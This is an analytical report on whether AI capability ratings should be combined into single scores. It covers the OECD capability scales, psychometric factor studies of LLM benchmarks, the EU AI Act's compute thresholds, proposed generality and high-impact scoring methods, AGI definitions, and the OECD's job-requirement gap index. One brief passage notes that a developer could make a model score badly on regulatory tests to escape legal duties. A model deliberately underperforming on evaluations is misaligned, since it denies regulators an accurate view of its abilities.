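A country's rank can change a lot under new weights even when the ranking as a whole barely changes. Makers of country indexes often defend their weights by showing that other weights give almost the same ranking, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. The World Bank's Doing Business index ranked 183 countries by how easy it was to run a company there, and a version with statistically derived weights had a correlation of 0.98 with the original. Yet Ravallion found a country that fell from about 50th place in the original to about 80th in the new version. In the handbook's worked example, an index of technological achievement in 23 countries, South Korea came 5th under the mean and 16th under the geometric mean, both with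 equal weights. It came 2nd when experts set the weights by comparing the indicators two at a time.

### Ranking profiles without weights

One profile dominates another if it is at least as high in every domain and higher in at least one. Checking for dominance requires no weights, no distances between levels, and no decision about whether a 3 in vision matches a 3 in language, because levels are compared only within each domain. Renumbering each scale separately would not change the result, as long as each scale kept its order.

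The drawback is that many pairs of profiles can't be ranked, such as A (3, 3, 3) and B (1, 2, 5), and this problem grows quickly with the number of domains. If levels were spread at random, one profile would dominate the other in about 42% of pairs with three domains, but in only about 2% of pairs with nine. The true figure for LLMs would be higher, because one LLM often beats another at nearly everything. An LLM and a factory robot could almost never be ranked against each other.

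Dominance works much better for comparisons over time. The OECD rates the best system in each domain, and the state of the art seldom gets worse, so unless the descriptors change, each edition should either match the last or dominate it. A government that only wants to know whether and where AI has advanced can see this from the profile. But it can't use dominance to judge whether a step in vision was bigger than a step in language.

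Counting wins is an intermediate method that ranks one profile above another if it leads in more domains. This also uses only the order of the levels, and weights can express importance by giving some domains more votes. But the results can be circular. For example, if system X is at levels 3, 2 and 1 in three domains, system Y at 2, 1 and 3, and system Z at 1, 3 and 2, then X beats Y in two domains, Y beats Z in two, and Z beats X in two. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, found this paradox in voting in the 18th century, and the OECD handbook treats indicators as voters who rank countries.

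Adding up each system's places in the rankings avoids such circles, but the order of two systems can then depend on which others are included. In one of the handbook's examples, seven indicators rank four countries, and removing the last-placed country reverses the order of the other three. Withdrawing a weak model could likewise change the winner on an AI leaderboard that sorts models by average place. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings can meet every reasonable requirement, so designers have to choose which fault to accept.

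### Do AI's abilities rise together?

A single score would lose little if systems that were good at one thing were good at everything. This is largely true of LLMs on the tests that researchers usually run. The evidence comes from factor analysis, a method psychologists have used since Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that people who did well on one kind of mental test tended to do well on others. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) presents a version in which LLMs are the test-takers and tasks are the questions. The method separates the variation that the tasks share from the variation specific to each. The paper describes the analogy with people as mathematical, and doesn't suggest that models think as people do.

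The more closely the tests are correlated, the more of the total variation one factor explains. If every pair of *K* tests has correlation *r*, a single component accounts for (1 + (*K* − 1) × *r*) / *K* of the total variation. Ten tests with correlations of 0.7 give 73%, and ten unrelated tests give 10%. In people, the general factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in cognitive test scores.

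The figures for LLMs are mostly higher. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews the earlier research, including a 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac. Four more analyses appeared in 2026: *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, and *AGC-Bench*, which tested only creativity.

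| Study | What it analysed | Variation explained by one factor |
|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models on 12 benchmarks | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models on 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* | Answers pooled from many benchmarks | Almost 70% |
| Krakauer | 19 models on 5 benchmarks | 90%, or 77% after removing the trend over time |
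| *AGC-Bench* | 83 models on 6 kinds of creative task | 81.5% |

Some of this agreement arises because newer models are better at almost everything. A sample from 2023 to 2025 will therefore show high correlations even if the abilities have little to do with one another. Krakauer found that release date alone accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variation in scores on each benchmark. Removing this time trend lowered the average correlation to 0.71, and with five tests the formula above then gives 77%, which is still a strong common factor. But this factor needn't be a general ability inside the models, because they also learn from much the same text and companies train with the well-known benchmarks in mind.

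The tests may be too similar. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* takes its 75% as evidence that many popular benchmarks measure the same thing, and proposes tests of more basic and distinct abilities instead. On that view, the common factor is a reason to find better tests before combining the results.

A single factor leaves out modest but easily recognised patterns. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* found up to three components stronger than chance would produce. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found that one factor fitted a set of leaderboard benchmarks, but that some links between benchmarks remained because of their content. Models that did better than expected on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, tended to do worse than expected on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats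 popular falsehoods.

In Krakauer's data, scores on competition mathematics and PhD-level science questions were still positively correlated after the common factor was removed, as were scores on school arithmetic and writing code. The two pairs were negatively correlated with each other, so a model could be unusually good at hard reasoning for its overall standard and unusually poor at routine execution. Some of this negative correlation is an artefact of the calculation, because removing a factor that weights five tests almost equally forces the remaining correlations to average about −0.25, and Krakauer's average was −0.24. The way the tests group is still informative, though it rests on 19 models.

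Krakauer also argues that the common factor is weakening. On four benchmarks, it explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among those released in the next six months, and 64% among those released from September 2024, when companies began selling reasoning models. The last figure comes from four models, far too few to establish a decline. The drop might also mean that the tests had become too easy, since models that all score close to 100% on a test can't differ much on it. When Krakauer added the models one by one to a single sample, the common factor's share never fell below 90%.

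These studies support a single AI rating less strongly than their percentages suggest. Factor analysis uses correlations, which don't depend on how high the scores are. If every model lost 40 points on the science test, each correlation would stay the same and one factor would explain just as much. A capability profile is meant to show that kind of difference, such as AI being strong in one domain and weak in another, even if the models rank identically in both.

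The studies also cover only language models taking written tests. AlphaZero and robot arms can't take a general knowledge exam, so no one can calculate how their abilities correlate with those of an LLM. The OECD's profile gives one rating per domain for the whole field, and correlations can't be calculated from nine ratings from one date. *AGC-Bench* reports the finding that is easiest to apply to the OECD's scales. It found a single factor across six kinds of creative work, and this factor hardly changed when the researchers left out story-writing. That is a good reason to give an LLM one rating for creativity, but not to average that rating with the one for manipulation.

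Some index makers use the first factor to set their weights, which seems to remove human judgment from the choice. Ravallion considers this sensible only when all the components are proxies for the same hidden quantity. The method gives little weight to any indicator that doesn't move with the rest. In an AI index, the rating for robot hands would probably get little weight, because robot hands have improved at a different pace from text, and that difference is one of the main things a labour ministry needs to know.

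### The case for one number

There are better arguments for composite scores than the factor studies. The economist Marc Fleurbaey argues in *On dashboards and indicators* (2026) that people who make decisions will combine the numbers whether or not a statistician does. He explains that anyone who makes consistent decisions from a dashboard, a set of separate indicators, is ranking combinations of indicator values, and a formula could represent that ranking. Without a shared formula, each official makes up a private one that nobody can check.

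This is also true of AI ratings. A minister who reads the nine ratings and funds retraining for translators before warehouse workers has weighed language against the manipulation of objects. But the argument assumes a decision-maker with a consistent aim, and it doesn't follow that different decision-makers should share a formula. Fleurbaey doesn't think they should. His brief recommends several indicators, each with its own dashboard, because people disagree about what makes a good society. It also recommends choosing the indicator first and letting it determine the domains. The OECD instead started with domains taken from psychology, which is a large part of why no obvious formula fits them.

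Health, schooling and income, which these country indexes combine, are all good things, so a higher score means that life has improved in at least one respect, and economists can argue about how much. A higher AI rating is neither good nor bad in itself, so no theory of social welfare will supply the weights, but a forecast might. Ravallion suggested that the World Bank could set the weights in its business index by measuring how each component affected investment and growth. A government could similarly ask which combination of ratings best predicted, say, how many firms adopted AI in an occupation. Researchers could then test the weights. One profile per edition wouldn't provide enough data to estimate them, so researchers would have to compare many occupations or many systems. The OECD's measure of the capability gap, which compares the ratings with what each job requires, is a step in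 this direction.

A law has to give a yes or no answer, but it can do so without averaging the ratings into a single score. It could apply to any system at level 4 in language and level 3 in problem solving, or to any system at level 4 in any three domains. Both rules use only the order of the levels, and a company could see which ratings had brought it within the law. The second rule treats all the domains as interchangeable, so legislators would still be making a judgement about importance, but a judge or a voter could understand it. Several of the frameworks that publish composite scores for AI exist to help regulators decide which systems a rule should cover.

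A single number is also easier to follow over time. The French government asked a commission led by Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi for better measures of progress than GDP. In its 2009 report, the commission conceded that dashboards lack the "powerful attraction of a single headline figure" and found large ones too jumbled, but it objected that people who build composite scores rarely justify the value judgments behind their weights. The OECD's *Beyond GDP*, which followed up the commission's work, says that no simple method can put every aspect of well-being into one number, and it still advocates a dashboard.

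AI ratings need a single headline number less than national well-being does, because nine ratings are few enough to print in a row. A newspaper that wants something shorter could report how many domains have reached each level. In November 2024, all nine were at level 2 or above, four were at level 3 or above, and none was at level 4. These counts treat the domains as equally important, but they don't assume that the steps between levels are equal in size, and one outstanding result can't hide several poor ones.

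The hardest objection for the OECD to answer is that it already combines different aspects of a capability within a domain. Under the "most aspects" rule, GPT-4o's memory made up for its lack of a body. If that is acceptable there, the OECD needs a better reason than a general dislike of composites for keeping nine separate ratings. In fact, it publishes composite indexes about countries and considers narrowly defined ones the best way to summarise qualitative information, though it warns that users "easily and often" misinterpret them.

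The best defence of the nine scales may be that each combines abilities only "narrowly". The aspects of language usually occur together in one system and serve the same purpose, so a user can make some sense of their combined level. A combined level for language and manipulation would be harder to interpret, because the two come from different machines and matter to different employers. The defence is weaker for social interaction, where GPT-4o and AIBO share a level.

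The 2009 report's ninth recommendation, that statistical offices publish the information others need to build their own summary measures, would suit AI ratings particularly well. Several such measures are possible, and each is suited to a different question. To follow the recommendation, the OECD would publish the level each leading system reached on every aspect of each scale, along with the rating. A hospital could then take the lowest rating among the abilities a nursing robot needs, and a translators' union could follow language alone.

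## Frameworks that combine domain ratings, and why

Most frameworks that combine ratings of AI come from regulators, who have to decide whether a company must follow a rule, or from researchers defining AGI, who have to decide which systems meet their definition.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Companies that put such models on the EU market must document them for the firms that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act treats models with "high-impact capabilities" as a systemic risk, meaning one that could significantly affect the EU market. Companies that offer these models must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against cyberattacks.

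The Act sets an absolute test for generality but a relative one for high-impact capabilities, which must match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. A model could therefore stop qualifying because its rivals had improved. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, lawmakers chose the relative test because systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities.

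Neither definition includes a method of measurement. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) conclude that models and their uses vary too much for anyone to list the capabilities that a general-purpose model must have. They instead use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, on a large amount of data typically takes about that much compute. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the threshold for general-purpose models.

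Compute is also a kind of composite, since it is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training data. The Commission prefers it because companies can estimate it fairly easily, but admits that it is an imperfect proxy for capability and allows exceptions. A model that only transcribes speech isn't general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 operations, while a model below the threshold is general-purpose if it turns out to be widely competent. Officials have to judge capability in these cases, and the guidelines contain no scale for doing so, although the Commission may consider benchmarks in future.

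The 10^25 threshold was still in the Act in July 2026. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that it dated from 2023 and that tens of models would probably exceed it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold as a priority for the year and the other criteria for systemic risk as a lower priority. Independent scientists advise the Commission on enforcing these rules. In late November 2026 they were still discussing the scope of their first work on evaluations, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

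### Four domains and one measure of generality

In October 2025 the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, published studies by outside experts on how officials could test capabilities directly. The studies express the experts' opinions and don't bind the Commission. Burden and colleagues dealt with generality and proposed a procedure in four steps:

1. Decide what to test. The tester specifies which tools the model may use, such as web search, because tools can greatly extend what it can do. Models that can't take instructions for varied tasks drop out here.
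2. Test the model in four domains: attention and search, comprehension and expression, conceptualisation and learning (which includes generalising from examples), and quantitative and logical reasoning.
3. Score each domain with the ADeLe method, which finds the level of difficulty at which the model succeeds half the time.
4. Combine the four scores and compare the result with a threshold.

Burden and colleagues chose the four domains from a list of fourteen that other researchers had adapted from a theory of human intelligence. They left out abilities such as navigation, social interaction and moving a body. They argue that many intellectually demanding tasks don't need movement, but accept that a different selection could be defensible.

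The last step compares the arithmetic and geometric means with the harmonic mean, which divides the number of scores by the sum of their reciprocals. Of the three, the harmonic mean is lowered most by weak scores. Suppose a model scores 5, 5, 5 and 1. Its arithmetic mean is 4, its geometric mean is about 3.3 and its harmonic mean is 4 / (1/5 + 1/5 + 1/5 + 1/1) = 2.5. With a threshold of 3, the model would count as general-purpose under the arithmetic and geometric means but not under the harmonic mean.

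Real models turned out to be much more balanced. Burden and colleagues calculated the three means for 15 LLMs, including these six.

| Model | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Highest threshold reached (3.5, 4.0 or 4.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.30 | 2.28 | 2.26 | None |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.73 | 3.71 | 3.70 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | 3.87 | 3.84 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | 4.13 | 4.11 | 4.09 | 4.0 |
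| o1-mini | 4.44 | 4.42 | 4.40 | 4.0 |
| o1 | 5.33 | 5.26 | 5.19 | 4.5 |

Under all three means, eight of the 15 models reach a threshold of 3.5, four reach 4.0 and only o1 reaches 4.5. The choice of threshold therefore matters far more than the choice of mean. Burden and colleagues suggest the arithmetic mean because it is the simplest.

Burden and colleagues also suggest that a threshold of 4.0 captures the models people would intuitively call general-purpose, such as GPT-4o, but their own table gives GPT-4o 3.90. A 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained on the output of its much larger R1 would pass. Llama 3.1 405B would fail, although Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train it, enough for the Act to presume that it has high-impact capabilities. This doesn't refute the method, since they deliberately leave the threshold to the regulator, but the results show how hard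 it would be to find one that matches both the compute rule and intuition.

It is also unclear what a score of 4.0 means in human terms. The Act requires a model to perform tasks "competently", and Burden and colleagues want to define that word by testing people on the same questions. By their convention, one person in 10,000 can do a task at level 4, whereas in the preprint that introduced ADeLe, the figure is one in 1,000. Either way, a model with a score of 4.0 succeeds half the time at tasks that hardly anyone can do, which is far more than most people mean by competence. Showing that only one person in 100,000 can do a task at the top of the scale would take about 100,000 volunteers, so Burden and colleagues propose testing people on questions of medium difficulty and extrapolating.

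Instead of averaging the ratings, they set a bar in each domain and count how many the model clears. They consider requiring three out of four, because even the best models have an occasional blind spot. But they also describe the four abilities as the minimum that a general-purpose model needs. If all four are necessary, a model that lacks one isn't general-purpose, and requiring only three is wrong. If some aren't necessary, the choice of these four needs a better justification.

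Under any of these rules, a small change near the threshold can reverse a model's status, and Burden and colleagues warn that companies might exploit this. They designed the approach to last about two years. They also plot the models' abilities against training compute, but the chart's scale stops at about 10^22 operations. Their formula (six times the number of parameters times the number of word fragments in the training data) gives more than 10^25 for the largest Llama model. A regulator therefore couldn't use the chart to check the Act's compute thresholds against measured ability.

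### A weighted score for high-impact capabilities

*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) starts from benchmarks instead of domains. It relies on the finding that a few underlying dimensions account for most of the differences between LLMs' benchmark scores, and treats the largest one as a measure of general capability.

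They recommend six benchmarks and use four in their worked example: MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond (very hard science questions), the most difficult level of MATH (mathematics problems) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). They gave these tests to 33 models. For each test, they subtracted the average score and divided by a measure of the spread, so that a test with widely scattered scores wouldn't dominate. Principal component analysis, a relative of factor analysis, then found the weighted combination along which the models differed most. Converted back to ordinary test scores between 0 and 1, the formula is:

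score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA Diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

The weights look unequal because of the conversion. On the standardised scores, each test has between 23% and 26% of the total weight. A score of zero is the average of the 33 models.

The regulator then chooses a model it considers borderline, and that model's score becomes the threshold. Hobbhahn and colleagues illustrate this with GPT-4o, which sets the threshold at 0.99.

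| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA Diamond | MATH | HumanEval | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 79% | 66% | 95% | 97% | 3.11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 56% | 57% | 94% | 1.78 |
| GPT-4o | 74% | 44% | 48% | 90% | 0.99 |
| Mistral Large | 70% | 42% | 56% | 87% | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 73% | 36% | 45% | 83% | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50% | 7% | 27% | 23% | −2.66 |

Nine of the 33 models reach the threshold. Mistral Large misses it by 0.05 and would have reached it with two more percentage points on GPQA Diamond. The formula lets strengths fully offset weaknesses, so a model that scores 10 points lower on GPQA Diamond can make up the difference by scoring about 14 points higher on MATH. A plain average of the four test scores, with GPT-4o again setting the threshold, picks out the same nine models. This supports the researchers' view that a simpler version would be easier to explain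 and would lose little.

They also propose a cheaper but much less forgiving first stage. A model that scored below 65% on MMLU-Pro would need no further tests, whatever else it could do. The rest would take GPQA Diamond and MATH, with minimum scores of 40% and 45%, and only models that passed this step would take the expensive tests, which involve work on software or machine-learning projects. The proposal doesn't make clear whether a model drops out after failing either GPQA Diamond or MATH, or only after failing both. Llama 3.1 405B fails GPQA Diamond but narrowly passes MATH, so whether it would continue depends on the answer, although its overall score is too low anyway. The minimum scores are only illustrative, and all nine qualifying models would have met them.

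The researchers admit that the data behind the example are poor. DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest models of early 2025, came third from the bottom because it kept reaching its output limit before answering. In a real assessment, a fault like this could exempt a leading model from the Act's strictest duties. The table also lists Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, at 73% on MATH, far above GPT-4o. That figure must be a mistake or a bad estimate of a missing result, and it affected both the weights and the ranking.

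Hobbhahn and colleagues tested the method by leaving out one benchmark at a time. About 96% of model pairs kept their order, which the researchers consider robust enough for practical purposes. But the law depends on the few models close to the threshold, and some of those could still cross it.

A company would also have a reason to do badly on these tests, since a low score would spare it legal duties. The researchers expect most companies to care too much about their reputation to do this. The researchers would also forbid training on the test questions. If the regulator got a better result from a model with the same methods, the regulator's figure would replace the company's.

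The two studies disagree about whether benchmark scores are a sound basis for a decision. Burden and colleagues reject simple averages of benchmark results because tests differ in difficulty, so a gain of 10 points from 90% means more than the same gain from 30%. Hobbhahn and colleagues partly answer this objection because they only compare models with each other, and every model takes the same tests. That answer wouldn't work for generality, which a model has or lacks regardless of how other models perform. Their score also has no fixed meaning, because its weights and zero point change whenever the tests or the models do. They recommend updating the tests and thresholds every six months, and they take no position on whether their method is suitable for classifying models in law.

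### Three approaches to AGI

The OECD suggests that level 5 on all nine of its scales would mark human-level general intelligence. A program with no body would miss that mark because it would fail on manipulation and robotic intelligence, however well it did on the other seven scales. The OECD expects AI to keep improving at different rates in different domains, and it thinks the separate ratings would still be useful if AGI arrived.

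Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI*, which Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues first published in November 2023, rates a system's performance and whether it is narrow or general. Its performance levels are Emerging (about as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better), Competent (at least as good as the median skilled adult), Expert (the top 10%), Virtuoso (the top 1%) and Superhuman (better than everyone). At the time, Morris and colleagues classed AlphaZero as Superhuman but narrow and ChatGPT as general but only Emerging. They judged that no general system had reached Competent.

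In this scheme, a general system is rated at a given level if it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. It can do very badly at one kind of task and still keep its rating. Physical tasks don't count, so the system doesn't need a body.

The OECD's complaint that Superhuman AGI is hard to measure is fair, but it compares the top level of Morris and colleagues' scheme with the OECD's own standard for human-level intelligence. Morris and colleagues thought their Competent level came closest to what people usually meant by AGI. That level requires matching the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, which is much easier than reaching level 5 on all nine OECD scales and would be easier to test than Superhuman.

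Google DeepMind later moved closer to the OECD's approach. Its paper *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) lists ten faculties, such as attention, memory and social cognition, and proposes comparing AI with a broad sample of adults on each. The result is a profile instead of a single level.

*A Definition of AGI* (Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, October 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It draws on the same theory of human intelligence as Burden and colleagues and divides cognition into ten domains, each worth 10 percentage points: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none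 for storing long-term memories.

Each domain contributes at most 10 points, so a model that far exceeds people at mathematics gets no extra credit. A total of 100% requires full marks in every domain. Within its ten domains, this definition of AGI is therefore as strict about weaknesses as the OECD's. Strengths make up for weaknesses only in scores below 100%. A system with full marks for everything except storing long-term memories would score 90%, but Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a kind of amnesia would severely limit it. They recommend publishing the ten scores along with the total.

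They also point out that strength in one domain can hide weakness in another. For example, a model that can't form lasting memories may seem to remember because it can reread a very long record of the conversation. A rater who overlooked this would rate its memory too highly, even when rating each domain separately.

The table shows how each framework would treat a system that meets the requirements in every domain but one, where it has almost no ability.

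| Framework | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | Nine scales, two of them for robots | Not human-level |
| *Levels of AGI* | Cognitive tasks, with no fixed list | Keeps its level if it still does well on most tasks |
| *A Definition of AGI* | Ten cognitive domains | About 90% |
| Burden and colleagues | Four cognitive domains | Depends on the average or the number of passes required |
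| Hobbhahn and colleagues | Four to six benchmarks | May drop out early; otherwise its strengths can compensate |

The percentage is the most convenient AGI measure for following progress, but it is easy to misread. The last 10 points could take longer than the first 50, so GPT-5's 57% doesn't mean researchers have done 57% of the work.

### Autonomy levels for unmanned vehicles

Engineers had a similar argument about single levels well before LLMs. From 2003, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) led a working group on the autonomy of unmanned vehicles. Its framework, *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems*, rated three aspects separately: how complex the vehicle's missions were, how difficult its surroundings were, and how little it depended on a human operator.

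A robot lawnmower needs almost no help, but it does an easy job on an easy surface. A bomb-disposal robot does a hard job in a dangerous place while an operator steers it. A single score would not help an army decide which to buy. A level based only on independence would rank the lawnmower higher, and an average of independence, task difficulty and environmental difficulty might rank the two about equal.

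The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, was more sceptical of autonomy levels. In a 2012 report, it found that studies of these levels did little to help designers and could be counterproductive, because they focused attention on the computer rather than on how the computer and its operator worked together. The Board also objected to the idea that a vehicle stays at one level for a whole mission, since a drone may fly itself to an area and then need a person to decide what to do there. It recommended that the department stop debating levels.

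Its point about operators also applies to the newer frameworks. Burden and colleagues require a model to take the tests without human help. This makes the results easier to compare, but it leaves out how well the model works with a person, and many employers would use it that way.

### The OECD's composite for countries

The OECD.AI Index, which compares countries, combines 28 indicators of how far governments have carried out the OECD's recommendation on AI. The indicators cover the recommendation's five areas of national policy: research and development, the wider AI ecosystem, governance, skills and the labour market, and international co-operation. The OECD had to estimate missing values and convert the indicators to a common scale before combining them. According to the OECD's *AI Index* page, policy makers wanted a comprehensive and authoritative index.

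Combining the indicators makes more sense here than it would for AI capabilities. Governments have endorsed the recommendation, so there is a reason to choose these components, and a higher score means that a country has done more of what it agreed to do. A higher AI rating has no such agreed meaning. Each government is also responsible for all five areas and can act on a poor result, whereas no one is responsible for all nine capability ratings, because they describe different machines from different companies.

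The country index lets governments compare themselves with one another, and a single figure is convenient for that. Officials who use the capability ratings to plan for work and schools, by contrast, need to know which abilities AI has. The index still has the usual problems of composites, and a government that scores badly has to return to the 28 indicators to find out what to change.

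## Comparing AI ratings with what jobs require

A capability profile describes what AI can do, but a labour ministry also needs to know what jobs require. The AI Capability Gap index, which the OECD published in May 2026, covers about 900 occupations and compares the levels each one requires on the nine scales with the levels AI has reached. A low score means that AI is close to having the abilities the job requires. The OECD treats this as a sign of high potential exposure, meaning that AI could change the job a good deal.

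### From a job description to a gap

The occupations come from O\*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that lists the tasks, working conditions and abilities for each occupation. The OECD chose it because it is detailed and because many other countries have adopted parts of its classification or compared it with their own. To find what a whole occupation or a single task requires, someone compares its description with the level descriptors for a scale and decides which level a worker needs to do it well.

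In its 2025 report on the indicators, the OECD worked through one of the tasks O\*NET lists for teachers, which is to adapt lessons and materials to pupils' differing needs and interests. The teacher has to explain things clearly to children of different abilities and backgrounds, build rapport and respond to emotional cues, and work out what is stopping a pupil or a group from understanding. The table shows the levels the OECD assigned minus AI's November 2024 ratings.

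| Domain | Level the task requires | AI's level | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Social interaction | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Problem solving | 4 | 2 | 2 |

AI falls furthest short in social interaction, so a school might let it draft three versions of a worksheet while the teacher decides which version each pupil gets.

The OECD calls these requirement levels tentative, and the two 5s look too high. No human would qualify for level 5 on either scale, so the task can't require it. If level 4 is enough in both domains, the gaps become 1, 2 and 2, and their sum falls from 7 to 5. The 5s could be right if a job "requires" a level whenever it calls for most of what the descriptor contains, which is how the experts seem to have rated AI systems. But then how a descriptor is read changes the result as much as two one-level advances in AI would.

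Someone has to make such judgements for 900 occupations and tens of thousands of tasks. In 2025 the OECD planned to survey people who know the jobs, covering a representative sample, then use AI and statistical inference to extend their answers to the rest of O\*NET and to ESCO, the European Union's classification of occupations and skills.

The extension is the step that most needs checking. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) objects to studies in which a language model rates jobs from bare task descriptions, because the answers may reflect only what the model has absorbed about those jobs. It proposes giving the model dated news reports and research papers, along with O\*NET's information on things like face-to-face contact and responsibility for other people's safety. The objection applies less strongly to the OECD's plan, in which the model would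 judge only what a job requires, not what AI can do. Even so, a model trained on thousands of articles about computers replacing clerks might set the requirements for clerical work too low. The simplest check would be to hide some of the experts' answers from the model and see whether it reproduces them. Before acting on a single occupation's score, officials should check whether its requirement levels came from experts or from the extension.

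Felstead, Gallie and colleagues (2025), in *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?*, also had language models rate tasks, but they kept the contents of jobs realistic by linking the ratings to what workers reported doing in Britain's Skills and Employment Surveys. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes that few countries have anything as detailed as O\*NET, the US database, so researchers elsewhere usually match its occupations to their national lists. This can misrepresent local jobs, since a bookkeeper in a small Italian firm may do rather different work from an American one with the same title.

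### Adding up the gaps

The OECD condenses the nine gaps for each occupation into one score, which Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* describes as a total. The scores that the press has reported fit this description. If AI is at its November 2024 levels, an occupation that needed level 5 in all nine domains would have gaps adding up to 23, or 2.6 on average. Several groups of occupations score between 4 and 7, which is impossible for an average but unremarkable for a sum. The simplest formula that fits is

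gap index = sum over the nine domains of max(0, required level − AI's level)

where max(0, …) means that a domain counts as zero if AI already meets or exceeds the requirement. Without this condition, AI's surplus ability in one domain would cancel a shortfall in another. A job that needed level 5 in social interaction but only level 2 in language, vision and knowledge would get a total of zero, although AI could not do the social part. Many clerical jobs would also score below zero, whereas the lowest scores that the press has reported are at or near zero.

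The reported scores are also compatible with a weighted sum. An unweighted sum counts a missing level in manipulation as much as a missing level in language, and both kinds of sum treat the steps of an ordinal scale as equal.

The OECD's 2025 technical report had already introduced an "AI Catch-Up Index", which linked the same indicators to occupational data to show which human abilities are most susceptible to automation. The gap index ranks occupations instead. The catch-up index would be useful to someone planning a school curriculum, who needs to know which abilities AI is catching up with, whatever jobs they belong to. The gap index would be useful to an employment service, which needs to know which workers to contact.

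### From office support to social work

The table gives the scores by occupational group, as reported in InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks* (2026) and Il Foglio's *In Italia c'è tanta paura per le conseguenze dell'AI ma poco utilizzo* (2026). The six figures that appear in both articles match.

| Occupational group | Gap index |
|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 0.8 |
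| Production | 2.0 |
| Food preparation and serving | 2.5 |
| Sales | 2.6 |
| Arts, sports and media | 4.2 |
| Management | 5.5 |
| Health practitioners | 5.7 |
| Education | 5.8 |
| Legal | 5.8 |
| Community and social service | 6.4 |

Billing clerks, file clerks, bookkeeping clerks and data entry keyers score at or near zero. Chief executives, psychiatrists, judges and firefighters are among the occupations furthest from AI's current abilities.

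The education score is lower than the teaching example would suggest. The gaps for that one task total 7 across three domains, while the whole group averages 5.8 across nine. The group probably includes less demanding jobs, such as teaching assistant, and the OECD may also have lowered its tentative 2025 levels.

AI comes surprisingly close to meeting the requirements of production and food preparation jobs, given that the work is manual. Part of the reason must be that the index counts all nine domains, and a machine operator or kitchen worker needs only modest levels in most of them. If AI fell one level short in both manipulation and robotic intelligence, the total would be 2, even if it could not do the job without closing both gaps. A low total here means that the work makes few demands on the other scales, and is little evidence of whether a factory can buy a suitable robot.

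A score of zero doesn't mean one machine could do the job. AI's ratings come from the best system in each domain, so a zero for file clerks means some system can read a letter and some system, possibly a different one, can pick up a sheet of paper. A firm with paper records would still need to find one machine that does both.

The zeros are also doubtful because of what O\*NET leaves out. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) points out that O\*NET's list of skills concentrates on those that distinguish one adult worker from another. It omits the basic mental capacities that all adults share, because employers don't need to ask for them, but AI may lack exactly these. For example, a new billing clerk learns the firm's odd invoicing rules within a few weeks by asking colleagues and making mistakes, but nobody would put this in a job description.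 In November 2024, AI was at level 3 on the OECD's knowledge scale, which doesn't include learning in real time, so AI's gap for the clerk's job in that domain is zero only if the job never needs such learning. The OECD's scales do cover memory and metacognition, so a careful judge would have to consider them, which is an advantage over studies that use O\*NET's own skills. But the judge would still be working from a job description that assumes these capacities without mentioning them.

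### What the total hides

Two jobs with the same total shortfall can have very different prospects. Suppose one job is helping bereaved customers close accounts, and AI meets every requirement except social interaction, where it is three levels short. The other is assessing insurance claims from written reports and photographs, and AI is one level short in each of language, problem solving and vision.

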